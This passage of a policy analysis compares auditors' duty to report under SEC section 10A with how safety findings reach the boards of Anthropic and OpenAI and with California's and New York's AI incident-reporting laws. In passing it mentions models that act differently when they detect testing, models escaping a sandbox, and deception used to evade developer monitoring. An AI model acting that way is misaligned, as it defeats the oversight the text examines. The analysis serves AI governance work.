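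5. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it must either resign or send the SEC its own report within one more business day.

The next paragraph of the law requires an auditor who resigns at the last step to send the report anyway, by the same deadline.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC. If the auditor has not received a copy of that notice by then, it has until the end of Wednesday to send the SEC its own report. Some commenters on the SEC's draft rule wanted five business days instead of one, but the SEC declined to change a period that Congress had set.

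Most of the delay is likely to come in the earlier steps, because they have no fixed deadlines. The auditor has to judge whether the company's response is "timely and appropriate", and a company can put off that judgment for some time by repeatedly promising to fix the problem.

### A copy for the auditor

The auditor must report to the SEC itself if it doesn't receive a copy of the company's notice, so it doesn't need to investigate whether the company sent one. Inspectors general have no such right to a copy when an agency head forwards their seven-day letter to Congress. At the EPA, Sheehan could only ask Wheeler to tell him when the letter went out.

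The copy also leaves a board with little to gain from silence. The board can delay the news by a day, but the SEC then receives the auditor's account without the company's reply. A company that files on time may add its own view under the rule the SEC adopted in 1997.

A weakness of that rule is that the company can send a summary instead of the auditor's full report. The auditor will see from its copy if the summary is misleading, but section 10A requires it to send its own report only when no copy arrives. A similar rule for the auditors of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities, was stricter on this point. As the SEC described it in 1997, the auditor had to write to the regulators within 24 hours if it received no copy of the firm's notice or disagreed with its contents.

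Notices and reports under section 10A are not public, so the section creates a duty to escalate but no right to publish. The SEC argued that early publication could interfere with an investigation, prejudice a trial or expose a confidential source, and that the reports might contain confidential commercial information. It still expected investors to benefit somewhat, since companies and auditors would be unlikely to publicly contradict what they had told the SEC in private.

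### Immunity for reporting and penalties for silence

Private parties cannot sue an auditor over a finding, conclusion or statement in a report it sends to the SEC under section 10A. Under the U.S. Code, this protection does not depend on the finding being correct. The SEC's rule extends it to a report that the company passes on, but not to the auditor's statements in other documents, although one commentator asked for that.

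Nothing in section 10A stops a company from replacing an auditor who reports it. Since 2002, however, the audit committee has been directly responsible for appointing and paying the auditor, so managers accused in a report do not make that decision. A company that changes auditors must also publicly disclose the change and certain disagreements with the former auditor.

An auditor who willfully fails to send a required report faces a civil penalty, and the SEC can also penalize anyone else who caused the failure. The SEC can use its general powers against auditors who never reported to the board. The best-known case concerned KPMG's audits of Xerox from 1997 through 2000. According to the SEC, a KPMG partner named Boyle received warnings of likely violations but did not report them to Xerox's audit committee or take the other steps in section 10A. In 2005, according to an SEC order, KPMG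 agreed to a court judgment that found it had violated the section and imposed a $10 million penalty. The SEC (2005) announced that the full settlement was $22 million, including $9.8 million in audit fees that KPMG had to give up.

In a more recent case against a much smaller firm, the SEC alleged that the Nigerian auditor Olayinka Oyebola and his firm knew a client was using forged audit reports and deliberately failed to tell the client's audit committee or the regulators. The case was not only about this failure to report, since the SEC also accused Oyebola of misleading another auditor. In August 2025 a court ordered Oyebola and the firm to pay $100,000 each, and the SEC suspended both, though they can apply for reinstatement after six years. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Suspends and Federal Court Fines Nigerian Audit Firm and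 its CEO* (2025).

Most auditors of companies with false accounts face no charges. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented financial statements, or 17%, and that it was significantly less likely to charge the largest firms. They caution that large firms may do better audits, and that auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case. The risk of punishment may have fallen since. *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for these audits, brought 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before. Those totals cover every kind of violation.

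### Twenty-nine reports in about seven years

Auditors and companies rarely use the procedure. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted six reports to the SEC by mid-December 1999 and another 23 by May 15, 2003, which is about seven a year in the later period. The SEC told GAO that it investigated all of them:

| Status in May 2003 | Companies reported |
|---|---|
| SEC had closed the matter without formal action | 11 |
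| SEC was still investigating | 10 |
| SEC had brought an action | 8 |

Eight of the 19 completed cases led to charges, a good yield for so few reports. Some of the other 11 ended because the company had corrected the problem to the SEC's satisfaction, and some because the company was tiny, no longer publicly traded or out of business.

By the same date, the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, the first in October 2000. Six had settled. In five of those, the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practicing before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid monetary penalties.

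The number of reports doesn't seem to have grown much. The SEC wrote in *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025), a paperwork notice, that it receives fewer than ten each year. It did not give an exact count or describe what happened to the reports.

### Quiet fixes, high thresholds and resignations

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told GAO that reports are rare, most likely because managers and boards usually deal with an illegal act once they hear about it. The SEC had hoped for this in 1997, when it predicted that the duty to report would give auditors more leverage over management. But the institute represents accountants and had not studied the question, and outsiders can hardly check its explanation because the reports are confidential.

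GAO's figures suggest that quiet correction can't fully explain why auditors filed so few reports. The SEC's enforcement division was handling about 600 cases a year, roughly 140 of which involved accounting or auditing. Even if every auditor's report had led to one of those 140 cases, about 95% of them would have come from other sources, such as news articles, letters and other agencies. The auditors in many of those cases may have noticed nothing, so the gap doesn't show how many kept quiet.

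The three conditions for going to the board are also hard to meet, especially the material effect on the financial statements. *A Return to Roots*, a 2023 speech by a PCAOB board member, gives the example of Wells Fargo, where employees had opened millions of phony accounts to meet sales targets. The bank's auditor told senators that the potential impact of this conduct "would likely be insignificant". Wells Fargo later paid nearly $5 billion in sanctions and agreed to a $1 billion settlement with shareholders.

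The auditor did not have the benefit of hindsight, but the law requires auditors to consider possible fines and damages. According to PCAOB's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024), even a small illegal payment can be material if it could lead to a large liability. The threshold is also less settled than the statute suggests. DiBianco and Lawrence (2007) reviewed the SEC's cases and noted that some implied that a mere disagreement over accounting standards could trigger an auditor's duties under section 10A.

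Auditors must also design their procedures to detect illegal acts that directly affect the accounts, such as breaches of tax law, but for laws that mainly concern a company's operations, they generally have to follow up only what comes to their attention. In 2023 the PCAOB proposed dropping this distinction, but the plan stalled after Trump's election. In June 2026 the PCAOB asked for public comment on whether to revisit the plan (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). The change might lead auditors to find more lawbreaking, but the material-effect condition for reporting to the SEC is in the statute, so only Congress could remove it.

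An auditor may also leave before the duty to report arises. The PCAOB guidance says that an auditor may decide it has to withdraw when a company refuses to correct an illegal act, even one that is not material. If the act is not material, the first of the three conditions is missing, so the SEC would receive no section 10A report. It would still receive the company's public notice of the change of auditors, which SEC staff read partly to spot cases where someone should have sent a report. GAO found that about 2,800 of these notices arrived in fiscal year 2002, roughly half of them because the large firm Arthur Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies. GAO did not say how many of the rest involved suspected lawbreaking.

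Finally, some auditors who should report don't, as KPMG's conduct at Xerox shows. The client pays the auditor and is likely to drop one that reports it to the SEC. The evidence isn't strong enough to say how much of the low count comes from auditors failing to report and how much from companies fixing problems in time.

### Lawbreaking and AI risk

Section 10A shows that Congress can make a private business send damaging information about itself to a regulator within a day without making that information public. Confidentiality matters for AI companies because their safety findings may contain trade secrets. But it would be a mistake to copy the rule without changing what triggers it.

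An auditor judges whether a company has probably broken a law and whether this affects its accounts. A safety researcher may find, without anyone having broken a law, that a model can help design a pathogen or that it behaves differently when it detects a test. Even if someone had broken one, the harm might fall on people outside the company and hardly appear in its financial statements, at least until they sued. The SEC can also check an auditor's silence against the law the company may have broken. Researchers can reasonably disagree about how dangerous a model is, so it would be much harder to punish one for not reporting.

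An auditor is an outside firm with other clients, professional standards and its own regulator, so it can survive losing one company's business, whereas a safety researcher who goes past the board may lose their whole income. The external auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire would be more like a listed company's auditor. The section also covers only companies that have registered securities, have public reporting duties or have filed to sell shares to the public, so it will generally not apply to an AI company that stays private.

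Section 10A gives employees of listed companies one route to the board. Every audit committee must have a procedure for receiving confidential, anonymous concerns from employees, but the procedure has to cover only questionable accounting and auditing. A researcher at a listed AI company who was worried about a model would need the company to provide another way to reach its directors.

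## How safety staff reach the board at Anthropic and OpenAI

Section 10A specifies when an auditor must go to a company's board, but AI companies mostly write their own rules for when a dangerous test result must reach the board. They publish these rules in a safety framework, which describes how a company tests its models, chooses safeguards and decides on releases. Anthropic's board receives each risk report along with employees' criticisms of the draft. A committee of OpenAI's board can stop a release, but executives first decide whether to accept the safety recommendations.

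### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. Anthropic's (2026) policy page, updated on December 2, still lists it as current. A staff member called the responsible scaling officer is in charge of carrying it out. In December 2025 that was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies.

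Anthropic commits to a risk report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and other employees comment on it. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, approve the report and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They must then "promptly" send their decisions, the report and the employees' feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect most of the directors.

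This is a little like a seven-day letter with the roles reversed, since the executives approve the text and the staff's comments accompany it. A director who reads the comments can see which objections the executives overruled. But the policy doesn't specify whether the board gets them in full or in summary, and it sets no deadline more specific than "promptly". The directors also normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it.

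The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers create anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, treats this as a special case with additional oversight. The extra check is sensible because a developer could use the argument to justify almost any release as long as a competitor was equally reckless. The policy doesn't state who judges whether a decision depends heavily enough on the argument to require this approval.

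At least 200 employees may read the final report without redactions. Until July, everyone with regular clearance could read that version, but they now get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The policy relies on readers of the full version to object if the public version leaves out something important.

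Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports, within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analyzed. Only the company's determination starts the 30 days, even if a researcher already thinks the model is that dangerous.

### Complaints that Anthropic broke its own policy

Anthropic employees can report a suspected breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, by name or anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the responsible scaling officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly and document both the report and its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated, and must be told promptly about any substantiated report that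 involves a material safety risk. Management can therefore reject a complaint but shouldn't be able to hide it from the directors for more than about three months. However, the company writes the updates, and the policy doesn't give the employee who complained a right to see them.

The policy guarantees that a complaint will go directly to a director only if it is about the responsible scaling officer. That director could be an executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned sale of shares, lists Amodei as a board member and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as the board's chair. Under the reporting rules that AIWI reviewed in December 2025, complaints about the officer went to the president. The scaling policy doesn't guarantee that complaints about the chief executive, who approves the risk reports jointly with the officer,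 will go to a director.

Anthropic revised its separate policy on reporting and retaliation in February 2026. The new version has more reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). Employees can also use a forum for general safety suggestions and an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, according to Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments.

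I think the more serious limitation is that these complaints must be about breaches of the policy. Suppose a researcher believes a model is too dangerous to release, but the officer and the chief executive have followed every step and disagree. Since the policy gives those two the "ultimate determination", their decision complies with it, and the researcher has no breach to report. The objection will reach the board if the researcher makes it while colleagues are reviewing a draft risk report. At other times, the policy gives the researcher no guaranteed way to raise it with a director.

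The officer also has conflicting jobs. He or she approves decisions to develop and deploy models, interprets the policy when it is unclear, and receives complaints that someone has broken it. An employee who thinks the officer misread the policy can go to the other executive instead.

### What the trustees can do

The Trust could be a stronger check than the complaint procedure because it can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. They also receive advance notice of certain major board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account by the company's outside counsel on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

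Since April 29, 2026, the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The company must brief them regularly on model training, test results and safeguards.

The quarterly updates on complaints, by contrast, go to the board, and the policy doesn't list the Trust as a recipient. The trustees could therefore receive every risk report and still not know that employees had alleged breaches, unless a director or an executive told them. The policy also doesn't set out a way for employees to write to the trustees.

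The Trust's power over the board is also limited. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. After the share sale, the founders' company will also hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, though not in elections for the directors the Trust chooses.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

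The Safety Advisory Group's role comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) wrote on May 28 that this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. By August, OpenAI was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The framework has two capability thresholds. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. A finding that a model is Critical can therefore delay the company's research as well as a product release.

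OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of company leaders from different departments. A researcher has to persuade them of a finding before it becomes a recommendation, which top leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI's one-paragraph outline of this process doesn't mention a deadline, a written reason for a rejection or a duty to send each recommendation to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees leadership's decisions, but it can do this well only if it learns about the rejections.

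Testers also depend on management, which can reorganize their teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The committee and the attorneys general

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would instead have created an entirely separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety or security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

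The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring and obtained several undertakings in October 2025 before letting it go ahead:

- The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the corporation's directors, as JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarizes.
- The committee can oversee and review the development of OpenAI's technology and stop the release of a new product, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the Delaware attorney general's statement.
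- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders, under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would have to be people who don't sit on the corporation's board. This and a duty to give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes come from Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

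The committee's power to stop a release is much greater than any power an inspector general has. The undertakings also depend less on OpenAI's goodwill than its framework does, because two state law enforcement officials negotiated them and can go to court.

They mostly describe what directors may do once they know about a problem, though, and give less detail on how directors find out. The Delaware conditions do give the nonprofit access to the corporation's employees, which might allow a director to question a researcher. But the same item covers access to models and operational support, so it looks designed for the nonprofit's own programs. The power to stop a release is also of limited use against a model that causes harm inside the company before release, as models did during tests in 2026.

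Critics doubt that the directors are independent enough to use their power. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly every director of the nonprofit also sat on the corporation's board in June 2026, about four months before the deadline for two of them to serve on only one board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

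The nonprofit's directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. Fried, a governance critic, conceded in an interview with Fortune that the current directors were unlikely to do anything crazy soon, but he worried about whether the structure would still work under their successors. An escalation right should probably be judged the same way, since a researcher may need it most when the people in charge are less sympathetic.

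### What OpenAI changed in autumn 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal it is still working toward.

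OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, covers research, internal use and public release. Models now train without a live internet connection, and each must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and its output ends within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

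An automatic stop has an advantage over any reporting procedure because nobody has to persuade a manager first. It suits events that a monitor can detect, such as an unexpected connection, but it can't settle disagreements about whether a test result makes a model too dangerous to release. The document's headings cover containment, testing, safeguards and incident handling, but not the board.

### Six questions about each route

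The table compares Anthropic's two routes with OpenAI's main one. "Not in outline" refers to OpenAI's short description of its process.

| | Anthropic: risk report | Anthropic: complaint of a breach | OpenAI: safeguard recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Three to six months pass | An employee suspects a breach | A model's capabilities call for safeguards |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and responsible officer approve the report | The employee files; the company judges the complaint | Advisory group recommends; leadership decides |
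| Can management edit or hold it? | It approves the text; staff feedback goes with it | Not stated; the board gets updates | Leadership can reject it |
| What is the deadline for the board? | "Promptly" after approval | Quarterly, or "promptly" if substantiated and serious | Not in outline |
| Does anyone record a refusal? | Not stated, but feedback goes to the board | Yes, in the company's findings | Not in outline |
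| Who can dismiss the person reporting? | Not stated | Not stated; Anthropic promises no retaliation | Not in outline |

The largest difference from inspectors general is in the last row. The rule on notice to Congress covers most inspectors general, but Anthropic's policy doesn't state who can remove the responsible scaling officer or require anyone to tell the Trust about a removal.

Google DeepMind is harder to compare. In December 2025, AIWI listed it with xAI, Meta and Mistral as companies that had published only fragments of a whistleblowing policy or none at all, while OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024. Outsiders therefore could not look up in a complete policy who receives a complaint at Google DeepMind or when a director hears about it. The company also belongs to Alphabet, whose board oversees search and advertising as well as AI.

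### When insiders and outsiders disagree about a threshold

Under Anthropic's policy, the directors and trustees were to receive the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, with the staff's feedback after the executives approved it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the section on automated research using a private version of the report and extensive other data.

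METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

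Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI research that dramatically speeds up AI progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

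The distinction could affect who checks the company's work. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crossed the threshold. If the company's progress has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, that duty arguably doesn't apply yet. The quoted passage also doesn't identify who made the determination, so it isn't evidence that the board or the Trust took part.

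OpenAI faced a similar judgment in August, when it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed this on August 18, and OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that in September the company decided not to release another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. OpenAI was willing to accept a commercial cost, but outsiders can't tell from the decision whether the advisory group, the executives or the board's committee insisted on it.

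### Rules that a company can rewrite

These decisions are also the best argument for handling findings inside a company, because executives can stop a training run within hours and already have clearance to see the evidence. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact trade secrets and details that someone could use to cause harm, and both are reasonable grounds for not sending every test result outside. AIWI, which often criticizes the companies, accepts that a well-designed internal system can reduce misconduct and catch problems early.

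But using such a system is risky for the employee. AIWI cites figures that 75% of successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021 began with an internal report, and that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. The two percentages describe different groups, so they don't measure how much an internal report raises the chance of retaliation. The 95% is also unsurprising, because a company can retaliate much more easily against someone it knows has complained.

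Another objection is that employees can't rely on a rule their employer can change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so employees may get no advance public notice. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, more than the number of major amendments to the Inspector General Act since 1978.

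Some of the changes strengthened oversight, such as the power to request reviews, which the Trust gained in April. The most important change that weakened it came in February, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse what its scorecard called a "walk-back on pause commitments".

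Anthropic may be right about competition, but the change removed a fairly clear breach that employees could report. An employee who saw the company train a model without adequate safeguards could once have called that a violation, but now may only be able to say that they disagree with the executives' judgment.

A company can respond to its own breach by relaxing the rule, as Anthropic did in an earlier case. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The lapse was minor, the reason was plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure. An inspector general who found that an agency had missed a legal deadline would also have reported it, but the agency couldn't then have extended the deadline by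 itself.

OpenAI has less freedom to rewrite its undertakings to the attorneys general, but those undertakings protect the committee's authority, not a researcher's access to it. Both companies also keep separate documents for their legal duties, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so breaking a promise in a voluntary policy doesn't automatically break the law.

Anthropic has made some promises that would be awkward to withdraw. It has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and to commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its main procedures. It also told employees in its reporting policy that the law protects them from retaliation when they report a breach internally. AIWI couldn't immediately tell which law the company meant. If such a law exists, an employee who loses their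 job over a complaint may be able to sue; otherwise, they would have to rely on Anthropic to enforce its own promise.

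## The incident-reporting laws of California and New York

California and New York both have laws that require the developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to the state. Companies can't change these requirements as they can their own safety policies. The duty to report falls on the company; safety staff don't have to report anything themselves, and they can't make the company report. California protects them from retaliation if they tell certain people about a serious danger, but New York's AI law has no such protection. By contrast, the law requires inspectors general and auditors of listed companies to report problems themselves.

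### Who must report in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

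The duty to report incidents covers only models above the computing threshold. Reports about smaller models are voluntary, even if the company that trained them also has models above the threshold, so more efficient training could exempt a dangerous model from the duty. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

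### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), or theft or alteration of them, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or injury;
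- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

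Only the deception category covers events in which nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, for example, the company would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if someone died or was injured as a result.

### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

The company has 15 days after "discovering" an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the emergency office can be short. It must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe the event plainly and state whether the company was using the model internally.

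SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a company could spend weeks deciding whether a model's deception materially increased the risk and then argue that the 15-day reporting period began only then. It is also unclear whether a company has discovered an incident when one of its researchers is convinced that one occurred but the managers disagree. SB 53 doesn't require the company to record a decision that an event was not an incident.

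Members of the public can also report incidents, through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A safety researcher could presumably use it, but the office is required to review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review those from the public.

### What the state learns and what the public learns

Large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to an inspector general's semiannual report, since they are due even when nothing has gone wrong. The difference is that management controls both the assessment and the summary.

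The summaries, incident reports and employee reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. State officials may pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train models of this size that the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying a company. The attorney general must produce a similar annual report on disclosures by employees.

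The duty to report to California is therefore "not the same as reporting the incident to the public", as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* puts it. Under SB 53, the state has a right to know about an incident, but nobody has a right to publish a particular incident without the company's consent.

### A penalty of at most $1 million

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to a company that fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own safety framework. For any company that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

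All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under that clause.

The best-known accusations so far have come from outside the companies and concern published documents. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

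All incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell when one is missing the way they can with a public document. The company's own staff are best placed to notice.

### Which employees California protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition covers most safety staff but seems to exclude contractors and outside evaluators. It may also exclude an engineer without these responsibilities who discovers a danger.

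A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
- the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers.

The first of these is hard to meet because of the figures in the definition of catastrophic risk. A researcher who found that a chatbot was encouraging self-harm in many separate conversations would probably not meet it, since no single incident would harm more than 50 people. But it is broader than the company's reporting duty, because the danger does not need to have harmed anyone yet and can come from a model below the computing threshold, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

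The second covers breaches of the company's safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish. This may be the law Anthropic had in mind when it told employees they were legally protected if they reported a breach internally. It would not cover the breach of a promise made only in a separate voluntary policy.

In California, a covered employee may take the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A company can't use a contract, including a nondisclosure agreement, to prevent this. The list does not include journalists or the public, so California has given safety staff a right to escalate but not to publish.

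The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. An employee who writes to it about a violation of the law may still have protection under California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. If the danger breaks no law, the employee has a weaker claim to protection and would do better to contact the attorney general.

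### Suing over retaliation

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that their disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

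Critics think the protection is too narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had reduced the number of eligible employees and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" seems too strong for employees whose job is safety, given the rules on evidence and temporary relief. It is a fairer description for the company's other employees, because although SB 53 leaves their rights under the general statute intact, that statute mainly covers violations of law, and an AI model can be dangerous without breaking the law.

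### A channel that must reach the directors

Large frontier developers must also provide a process for covered employees to report the same two kinds of problem anonymously inside the company, and employees need only believe in good faith that the problem exists. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

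SB 53 fills part of the gap in Anthropic's complaint procedure, which covers only breaches of the company's policy. It lets a researcher report a danger that breaches no policy, and the company must tell its directors about the report even if an executive rejects the concern.

A disclosure made just after one quarterly update could take about three months to reach the directors, and the company might release the model in the meantime. The law doesn't require the directors to discuss the disclosure or reply to it, and it doesn't mention bodies outside the company's board, such as the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors.

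The difference between "good faith" and "reasonable cause" could also leave an employee unprotected. An employee may report an honest but poorly supported suspicion through the internal channel, which requires only good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee had reasonable cause. If the company worked out who had sent an anonymous report, the employee might have to show that the suspicion had been reasonable.

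### New York's 72 hours

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State New York (2025) described her proposal as a complete rewrite that legislators at first rejected, and reported that they strengthened it before she signed.

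The rewrite is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul had signed by March 27, 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). It takes its definitions of a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word from California, but several of its rules are stricter:

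| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts |
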